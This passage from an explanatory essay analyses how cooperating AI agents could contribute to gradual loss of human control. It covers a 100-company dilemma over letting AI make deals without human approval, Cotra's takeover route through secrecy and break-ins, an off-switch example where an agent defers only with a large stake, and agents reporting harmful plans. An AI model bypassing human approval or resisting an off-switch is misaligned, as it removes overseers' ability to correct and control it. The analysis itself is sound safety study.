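Some readers have objected that the story depends on badly aligned systems after all, because a company whose software served its shareholders would not maximise production to the point where they died. They are partly right, since the companies' real goals in the story come from training that rewarded productive business practices. But even systems that served their owners perfectly could contribute to a loss of control. Suppose 100 companies can each earn 10 by letting their AI systems make deals without human approval. Each company that does this also makes the economy harder to control, which costs the owners of every company 0.5. Going ahead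 gains a company's owners 9.5, whatever the other companies do. But if all 100 go ahead, each company's owners earn 10 and lose 50, leaving them 40 worse off than if none had.

This is a social dilemma, and a loyal AI system would advise its owners to go ahead. The companies need a binding agreement to keep people involved, like the contracts that made agents hold back on the test machine. Their AI systems could help negotiate it. In Critch's story, the systems cooperate very well on individual deals but do nothing about the combined harm those deals cause.

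This is a scenario rather than a forecast, and no country has an economy like this yet. Companies may keep people involved because customers or courts insist on it, and a process that takes years gives voters time to react. But gradual loss of control requires fewer unusual events than Cotra's route, because it doesn't depend on secrecy or break-ins.

### When cooperation protects people

Whether cooperation among agents protects people depends first on whether the agents also care what happens to people. The July agents often gave up some of their own chances to help other agents, but few showed any concern for Hugging Face or its users. The same inclination to help could have led them to protect the company if they had also considered its users worth helping.

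The size of the stake an agent needs depends on the decision. In the example of the machine's users, a 15% stake was enough to prevent a risky demand. In the earlier off-switch example, an agent needed a stake of more than 100% in the company's result before it would wait for a person to decide. Training agents to care a little about people could therefore prevent many conflicts without making them give way when their own task is at risk.

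A few agents that cooperate with people can also protect them by reporting a harmful plan. If 700 agents decide independently whether to report, each needs only about a 0.66% chance of doing so to make at least one report 99% likely. The decisions would not be independent if they relied on a disposition that a whole generation of copies might lack. Patel thinks that a wider variety of models would make a report more likely. Cotra doubts that publicly available models could keep the most advanced systems in check, because the public models would be much less capable.

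More frequent reports would also bring more false alarms. If 20,000 agents each had a 1% chance of wrongly reporting harmless work, people would receive about 200 false reports and might then ignore a true one. An agent therefore has to be able to recognise a harmful plan as well as be willing to report it.
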